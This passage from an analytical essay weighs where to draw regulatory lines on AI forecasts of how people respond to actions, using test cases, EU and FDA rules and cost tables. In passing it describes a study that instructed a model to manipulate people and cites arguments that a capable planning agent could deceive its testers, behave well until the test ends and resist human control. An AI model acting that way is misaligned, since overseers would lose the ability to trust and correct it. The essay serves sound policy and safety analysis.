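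The narrower line would still exclude forecasts about the minimum wage, the price cut and the vaccination messages, because each depends on how people respond. It would also restrict open research. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The training improved the models' predictions, including for studies that were not in the training data. A health agency could use a model like this to choose an honest message, and a campaign could use it to choose a false one.

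The line does not cover dangers that work through things, such as an attack on a computer network. This gap is the easiest to defend because developers can set separate limits for weapons and cyberattacks. Treating every employer, shop and health agency as a possible threat is harder to defend.

### Opponents who would resist

Drawing the line around forecasts about opponents fits the danger claim better, because the claim's third premise is about people who resist. This line excludes the doctor and the health agency. Some people will argue with a vaccination message, but they aren't trying to defeat the agency's plans. The minimum wage is a less clear case, because some employers may try to avoid paying it.

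The line does exclude the price cut, which was worth making only if the rival was unlikely to match it. It also excludes merger reviews, which involve forecasting how the remaining firms will respond. It would also exclude defence ministries' forecasts of whether a show of strength would deter or provoke an attack, and police forecasts of how a criminal gang would react to more patrols.

The line may miss the deceived voters. People who don't know they are being deceived don't resist, so if the deception works, the campaign never has to forecast resistance. The line also misses slow delegation, in which people hand over power willingly.

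One fix would be to count everyone who would resist if they knew what was happening. That would include the deceived voters, but also many people firms and agencies deal with every day. For example, a customer who pays 10 in a price test might well object if they learned that the shop offered others a price of 9.

Another revision would exempt commercial rivals and cover only opponents who hold public power. The price cut would then be acceptable, but a party planning to defeat a governor in a fair election would not be allowed to forecast the governor's response. The revision would also cause problems for the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts how state governments will react to losing federal money.

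### Long time horizons

A supporter of a time limit could argue that taking and keeping power requires plans that last for years, while most everyday choices play out quickly. The EU Code's list of risk sources includes "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", which suggests some official support for this idea.

The line sorts the six test cases badly. It covers the minimum wage, whose effects on jobs may take years to appear. It also covers prescribing a statin, where the doctor cares about the next ten years, but not an antibiotic, where only the next week matters. It misses deception in the last weeks before an election. It may also miss a seizure of power, which may take years to prepare or happen within days.

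A shorter limit would cover more of the dangerous cases, but also more of the legitimate ones. A one-week limit, for example, would cover almost any price change or vaccination campaign.

Users can also build long forecasts from short ones. Someone who wants a two-year forecast can ask what an action will lead to after one month, describe the result as the new starting point, and repeat. A one-step model, like the one in the theorem about general agents, can forecast many steps ahead in the same way.

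A defender could reply that errors accumulate. If each monthly forecast has a 95% chance of being right, and errors in different months are independent, the chance that all 24 are right is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. This makes the method less useful, but it can still help because a planner rarely needs every intermediate step to be right. Direct forecasts also tend to become less accurate over longer periods.

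### Deception or coercion

The most promising place to draw the line is around forecasts about actions that deceive or coerce the people they affect. This includes both dangerous cases and excludes the drug, the price cut and honest vaccination messages.

To apply it, a developer needs definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes several kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to consider these. Manipulation deliberately gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion forcibly restricts people's choices.

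By that definition, the minimum wage is coercive, because employers can no longer choose to pay less. So are taxes, speed limits and most other laws. Someone defending the line would probably limit it to unlawful coercion. This would exclude the minimum wage and still cover the seizure of power, but a model would then need to determine what is lawful as well as what is coercive.

Vaccination messages also come close to the line. Akbulut and colleagues identify eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and pressure to conform. A message that describes how measles can kill a child, or that says most parents at a school have vaccinated their children, might contain one of these cues and still be true. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) contrasts an AI model that uses facts to help someone make a good health decision with one that uses fear to push them into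 a bad one. Those two are easy to tell apart, but a true and frightening message that leads to a good decision uses facts like the first and fear like the second.

*Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025) includes a pilot study in which language models and two people with average expertise wrote replies to 40 anti-vaccine tweets. Even small models often did better than the people on factual accuracy and coherence. But an accurate and coherent reply may not persuade anyone to get vaccinated, so a health agency would need to forecast or test the effects of such replies before choosing among them.

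Agencies may also need to forecast the effects of other people's deception. Scientific American's *AI Tool Predicts Whether Online Health Misinformation Will Cause Real-World Harm* describes a tool that linked the wording of misleading Reddit posts to people's later refusal of COVID vaccines. An agency could use such a tool to decide which false claims to answer first. A rule against all forecasts about deception would exclude this protective use. The rule would have to cover only deception that the user intends to carry out, and the user's question may not reveal that intent.

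Deceptive users have another advantage, because a forecaster often doesn't need to know whether a message is true. Voters who believe a claim respond the same way whether it is true or false, at least until someone exposes the falsehood. A campaign could therefore ask how voters would respond to certain wording without mentioning that the claim is false. A model could recognise a false claim about a public record, but probably not one about a private conversation.

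The line also does not cover harm done by honest means. Someone could use true statements, and be open about their aims, to persuade people to support a policy that turns out to be disastrous. A defender of the line can reasonably accept this gap, because people in a free society are allowed to persuade each other of bad ideas.

### Existing rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already draws a line of this kind with its ban on harmful manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if four conditions all hold. Someone must market, deploy or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

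According to the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

A campaign that used an AI system to deceive voters could fall under the first ban if the harm were significant. The vaccination messages would not, as long as they were honest and left people able to make an informed choice. But Article 5 has no specific ban on planning a seizure of power, and a group that relied on force would not be manipulating anyone. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to these bans.

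Article 5 bans using an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The banned prediction is a plain forecast, because it concerns what someone will do rather than what would follow from an action. The article has no similar ban on action-conditional forecasts.

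The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes the risk of harmful manipulation more broadly, as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe. It covers persuasion, deception and individually tailored messages aimed at large groups or important decision-makers. Vaccination campaigns also use persuasion to reach large populations, so an honest campaign falls outside the description only because of the word "distortion". The Code treats a seizure of power separately, listing "concentration of power" among the examples that developers must consider when they identify a model's possible risks.

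Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in an earlier version. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google recommends less strict security for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, partly because manipulation would do harm more slowly and society could defend itself.

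Google's other misuse thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model's help to human plotters would therefore count under these thresholds only if it involved one of those. Google also tracks whether a model could understand its situation and get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. This is close to Carlsmith's concern, but Google's definition doesn't mention forecasting the effects of actions.

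### Whether the deception line is still about forecasting

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies to test whether a model can manipulate people. The studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with Gemini 3 Pro or reading information cards. Both the model and the cards argued for one side. The researchers then gave participants chances to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

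In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses in the first version contained at least one manipulative cue, against 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. On this topic, the researchers therefore had to look at the tactics as well as the changes in belief to tell which version had manipulated people more.

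The model never had to forecast how people would respond. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also measures people's views before and after a conversation. A model could do well on either test by using tactics that worked in its training, without making an explicit forecast. A model that predicts people's reactions accurately might never manipulate anyone.

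Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. A company could therefore break the rule without having predicted how its system would affect people.

Lawful and unlawful campaigns can use the same forecast. An article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes researchers who used language models to simulate how an election message spreads through a social network. In their simulation, the message had a much smaller effect on people who saw only their friends' related posts than an earlier experiment on Facebook had found. A better simulation would help both a charity that wants more people to vote and a campaign that wants to mislead them. The misleading campaign is wrong because it deceives people, and it would be wrong even if it had guessed at its effects.

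A defender of the danger claim can still say that forecasting makes deception more effective. A campaign that can test a thousand false messages on simulated voters will probably find a more harmful one than a campaign that has to guess. Shevlane and colleagues had a similar reason for including accurate predictions of a lie's effect among the skills of deception. This is a good reason for a model to refuse to forecast how well a user's planned lie would work. But forecasting is then one way of helping with deception, alongside writing the false message or choosing whom to send it to, and that isn't a reason to treat the ability to forecast as a sign of danger by itself.

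Applying these rules also requires action-conditional forecasts about people. To decide whether a system is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, a company or regulator has to forecast what will happen if people use it. Google defines the additional harm in its threshold relative to a world without generative AI, so it has to compare two futures. Google's experiments can't settle the matter alone, because causing participants serious harm would be unethical. The studies used invented charities, investment funds and food supplements, and small sums of money, so someone still has to forecast how the same model would affect a real election.

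## Lines drawn by who uses the forecast, how, and how good it is

A forecast of how people will respond to a message could come from a program that answers one question for a health agency, or from one that tries thousands of messages and sends out the most effective. A supporter of the danger claim could therefore draw the line based on the software and its users instead of the subject of the forecast. Each of the five lines below would restrict some legitimate uses and miss some ways of deceiving voters or seizing power.

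| What the line restricts | Legitimate use it would affect | Harmful use it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that search over actions | Finding the best of all approved drugs | Plotters who list their own plans and ask about each |
| Systems that carry out the action | Adjusting prices automatically | Plotters who read the forecast and then act |
| Systems that allow for the effect of their own forecast | Publishing a forecast about the minimum wage | Any plan that stays secret |
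| Users or purposes without approval | Helping a small charity choose vaccination messages | A minister who plans to seize power |
| Systems that outperform the best human teams | Better forecasts of what a drug will do | Thousands of cheap, mediocre forecasts |

### Finding actions and carrying them out

If a forecaster assesses only the options it receives, its user still has to think of a good plan. The argument for restricting systems that search for plans is that they remove this need.

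Each of the six test decisions can fall on either side of this line. A doctor comparing two drugs would be unaffected, but one who asks which of 30 approved drugs would help most would need a search. A government might have only three proposals for the minimum wage, while a firm that wants the most profitable price has to consider many prices. Plotters who write down their own plans and ask for a forecast of each would not cross the line. They could also write a short program that generates 1,000 plans, requests a forecast for each and keeps the best. A developer might notice the number of requests, but a firm comparing offers for different groups of customers would also make thousands.

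The change from assessing options to searching for them can also be gradual. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools that Forethought would like people to build. One would compare what happens under different actions. The user would describe a situation and a proposed intervention, and the program would run hundreds of simulations in which AI plays the main actors and a "game master" determines what follows from their choices. This basic version would only assess what the user proposes, but an optional feature would search for points where a small change could swing the outcome. That would show the user where to look for an action without naming one.

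In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part of the system would generate theories that might explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

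They also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. This estimate, P(harm | do(action)), is an action-conditional forecast, and it would have to be good to catch a capable agent's mistakes or schemes. So a prominent AI safety proposal depends on the same ability that is a warning sign according to the danger claim.

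In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. These agents prefer one plan to another because they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. Such an agent has a reason to deceive people and resist their control if this would help it reach the goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, but without that chance the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

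This proposal is much narrower than the danger claim, because it covers only capable agents with long-term goals, not everything that can forecast the effects of an action. Most decision support doesn't need such an agent, since a person supplies the goal and makes the decision. Some official planning comes closer, such as a program that picks the budget with the best expected results over ten years. That program would be comparing plans by a long-term goal, so whether the ban covered it would depend on what counts as "sufficiently capable". The ban would not cover a tool that answers human plotters' questions, because a person would be doing the long-term planning.

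Another line would restrict systems that act. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. This addresses the fear that an AI system will take power by itself, since it would have to act to do so, but it does little about misuse. In all six test cases, a person could read the forecast and then act, so the line need not affect any of them. It would apply if the firm's software changed prices itself or the campaign's software sent out the false messages. It would also apply to a data-centre controller that adjusts the fans itself, unless the rule took account of how much harm an action could do.

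### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

American law on medical software already contains a line based on what the software does and whether its user can review the reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

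1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health-care professional without directing or replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely mainly on the software.

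FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also show the doctor which information about the patient is missing. FDA does not consider the criterion met if the decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review this information. FDA also notes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions increases under time pressure.

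The examples in the guidance and in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), show that the type of forecast matters little.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient, using outcomes reported in clinical studies | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications in the year after a lung transplant | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
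| Estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts from daily measurements whether a heart-failure patient will need to go into hospital | Device |

The first two tools come close to action-conditional forecasting, because they estimate how patients do on each drug or after a transplant. The first also searches among the drugs. The other two make plain forecasts, but FDA regulates them more strictly because doctors may have to act on them immediately.

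This line would allow most of what the doctor in the test case needs. A similar line could work for the minimum wage, since officials usually have months to examine an estimate. But plotters can also examine the reasoning behind a forecast, and they have good reason to. Letting users check the reasoning protects them, and a doctor's patients, from the software's mistakes, but it doesn't protect anyone from the user. It would help against one danger Carlsmith lists, an AI system that seeks power by misleading people, because users who can check forecasts would be harder to mislead with biased ones. That protection would weaken if the system could construct arguments whose flaws its users can't detect.

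The guidance also shows how hard it is to turn "supports a decision" into a rule. FDA's 2022 version required software to offer a list of options. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that developers then seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation in such cases. According to Covington, FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate, or what makes a decision time-critical. FDA also allows ranked lists, and a busy doctor may treat "drug A, then drug B" in much the same way as "prescribe drug A".

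The FDA is considering a more graded approach for generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper the agency published in August. The agency would judge a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The scale for independence runs from a program that gives a health risk score to one that prescribes medication by itself. The same chatbot can move along this scale within a conversation, starting by giving information and ending by giving instructions. Judging systems by independence and harm together would exempt the data-centre controller.

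### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system that allows for the effect of its own forecast may seem closer to manipulation than one that treats the world as fixed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the mathematics of such forecasts in the original paper on performative prediction. Let θ be the numbers that define a predictive model and D(θ) the distribution of cases that arise when people use the model. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's error on a case Z. A model θₛ is "performatively stable" if

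θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

This means that no other model would have a lower average error on the cases that arise when people use θₛ. A "performatively optimal" model instead minimises the error on the cases that its own use produces:

θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

To find the optimum, a developer has to consider how changing the model would change the cases.

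Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip takes 45 − 0.5f minutes when a traffic service forecasts f minutes, because longer forecasts put drivers off. A forecast of 20 minutes leads to a trip of 35. If the service then forecasts 35, the trip takes 27.5. After a few more corrections, the forecast settles near 30, which is stable because a forecast of 30 minutes leads to a 30-minute trip. The service makes these corrections from new data, without any model of how drivers react.

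This doesn't always work. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, so that the trip took 75 − 1.5f minutes, the forecasts would go from 20 to 45 to 7.5, and the swings would keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if people's response is weak enough and the error function has certain mathematical properties. A rule against accounting for a forecast's own effect would be hard to apply, because ordinary retraining can produce the same forecasts.

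Forecasts can cause harm when more than one would be accurate if announced. For example, a bank's customers might believe a well-known forecaster. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the bank will fail, most customers leave their money there and the chance is 10%. If the forecaster gives 95%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0475, where lower is better. A system that chose its forecasts only to get the best score would therefore announce 95% and probably ruin the bank.

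The trouble here comes from choosing a forecast for its effects rather than from knowing what those effects are. A developer could ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which removes the system's opportunity to influence the result. But a health agency or a government would often need a forecast that accounts for how people respond to it. An agency that publishes an estimate of hospital admissions needs to know how many people will stay at home after reading it. Employers might change their hiring after an official forecast about the minimum wage.

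The line does even worse on the two dangerous test cases. A campaign that plans to deceive voters won't publish its forecast of how well the deception will work, and plotters won't publish theirs. If nobody else sees a forecast, the forecaster only has to account for how its own side will use it.

### Who gets access

None of these lines depends on what the user intends, which is the main difference between the health agency and the deceptive campaign. A developer could let hospitals, ministries and firms use strong forecasting tools after checking their identity and purpose, and refuse everyone else. If the checks were perfect, this policy would sort all six cases correctly.

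Forethought expects that its tools could help people plan ways to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. It also worries that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users could outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. But it concludes that the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, partly because an advantage in information is harder to exploit when others have similar analyses. Its best guess is that the overall effect would be positive, though it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

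Restricting access would address the lone schemer but could make the second problem worse, because large institutions can most easily prove who they are. A small charity might have to choose its vaccination messages without the tool while a big company used it to plan against competitors. The check would also fail in some of the worst cases, since a minister who intends to cancel an election works for a legitimate institution and can give a legitimate reason for asking how the courts would respond.

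Developers and laboratories already apply such checks in cyber security and biology, where the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that companies making DNA to order screen both customers and sequences. For models with strong cyber skills, it recommends structured access, which limits who can use a model and how. Simply withholding those models would leave in place software weaknesses that defenders could use them to find. The paper also recommends giving defenders secure access to advanced models, and cites systems in a US government competition that found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

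DNA synthesis and security testing both have something to check besides the customer's intentions. A company that makes DNA can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, and a security tester can show written permission from the network's owner. A request for a forecast of how a governor would respond to a general strike comes with no such evidence, and a union, a journalist and a plotter could all make it in the same words.

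CSIS also argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, not simply when it is impressive. Whether it does so depends on what the person or group already has. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet when 153 people attempted multistage laboratory work, using models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it. The models helped with planning but not with materials or manual skill.

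Someone who wants to seize power likewise needs resources besides a forecast, such as soldiers, money or control of an institution. People who already have these resources may gain the most from a good forecast, and many of them would probably pass a check on users.

### Better than the best human teams

The systems Carlsmith considers dangerous outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, so a danger threshold could start at that level. Below it, a government or company with enough money could hire people who forecast at least as well as the system.

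A line drawn by how good the forecast is ignores the subject and the user, so it applies equally to all six test cases. A ban based on it would take forecasts away just when they became better than anything else people could get. A patient with cancer has no reason to prefer a forecast only as good as the best doctors' over a better one, and states planning for the Medicaid work requirement would welcome a model that clearly beat the experts.

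The line also misses worse forecasts that take very little time and effort to make. Suppose 1% of the plans a group could think of would succeed. An expert team that never makes a mistake but has time to assess only ten plans has about a 10% chance of finding a good one. A program that assesses 1,000 plans but identifies only half of the good ones has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The program would be less useful if it also rated many bad plans as good, but it could still give the experts a short list.

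CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model, because the gain depends on the user. A national intelligence service already has expert analysts, so a model of ordinary professional quality would add little. A small extremist group with no analysts might gain much more from the same model, so "the best human teams" are not always the right comparison.

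An evaluator would also need to know how good the best human teams are at the relevant task. AI systems have roughly caught up with them on plain forecasts, but no comparable record exists for forecasts of the effects of a government's or a rebel's actions. Human forecasts about actions that nobody took are also difficult to score.

### Forbidding and scrutinising

Doctors' and governments' need for an ability is a strong reason not to ban it, but only a moderate reason not to set a threshold that triggers testing or safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treatment tool would save 100 lives a year. A ban would prevent it from saving those 100 lives every year, while a threshold that required three months of tests would prevent it from saving 25 lives once, if the tool passed. The FDA's line is a threshold. Software that counts as a device must meet more requirements, but hospitals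 can use it once it does.

Cohen and colleagues ask for a ban because they think a capable long-term planning agent could pass its tests by behaving well. If they are right, a rule that triggers testing would give false reassurance about such agents. This argument doesn't support banning forecasters in general, since a program that only answers questions and has no goals of its own has no motive to deceive its testers.

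Legitimate use also makes scrutiny less effective, because the few harmful cases are harder to find among many harmless ones. In another invented example, an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 400,000 ask for action-conditional forecasts. Of those 400,000, 20 are harmful, and none of the other requests are. The company can review all 400,000 or use a narrower flag.

| | Every action-conditional request | Narrower flag |
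|---|---|---|
| Requests to review | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 20 | 15 |
| Harmful requests missed | 0 | 5 |
| Reviews per harmful request caught | 20,000 | About 133 |

At five minutes per request, reviewing the whole class would take about 33,000 hours, compared with 167 for the narrower flag. Mistakes would be a bigger problem than the hours. Suppose the reviewers recognise every harmful request they see but also wrongly judge 1% of the harmless ones to be harmful. If they reviewed the whole class, they would suspect about 4,000 harmless requests and the 20 harmful ones, so only 0.5% of their suspicions would be right. With the narrower flag, they would suspect about 20 harmless requests and 15 harmful ones, so 43% would be right.

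The narrower flag could combine several of the lines that fail separately, for example by covering only unverified users' requests to search for ways to deceive or defeat particular officials. But the five requests it misses may be the most dangerous, because careful plotters would learn to avoid whatever triggers it.

Whether to accept those five misses depends on how bad they could be. Catching them by reviewing the whole class would take 398,000 extra reviews, or about 80,000 per miss. If a review costs $5, that is about $400,000 for each additional harmful request caught. The price would be low if one of the five was likely to lead to a seizure of power, and very high if they were all petty frauds. The company would also suspect nearly 4,000 more innocent requests.

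A threshold for whole models involves far fewer cases. An evaluator might have 50 new models to test in a year instead of 400,000 requests to read, so a broad trigger could be practical even if most of the models were harmless. But if nearly all new general models can forecast the effects of actions to some degree, a low threshold would mean testing nearly all of them. Such broad testing may well be sensible, but someone could support it without believing that this ability is the dangerous one.
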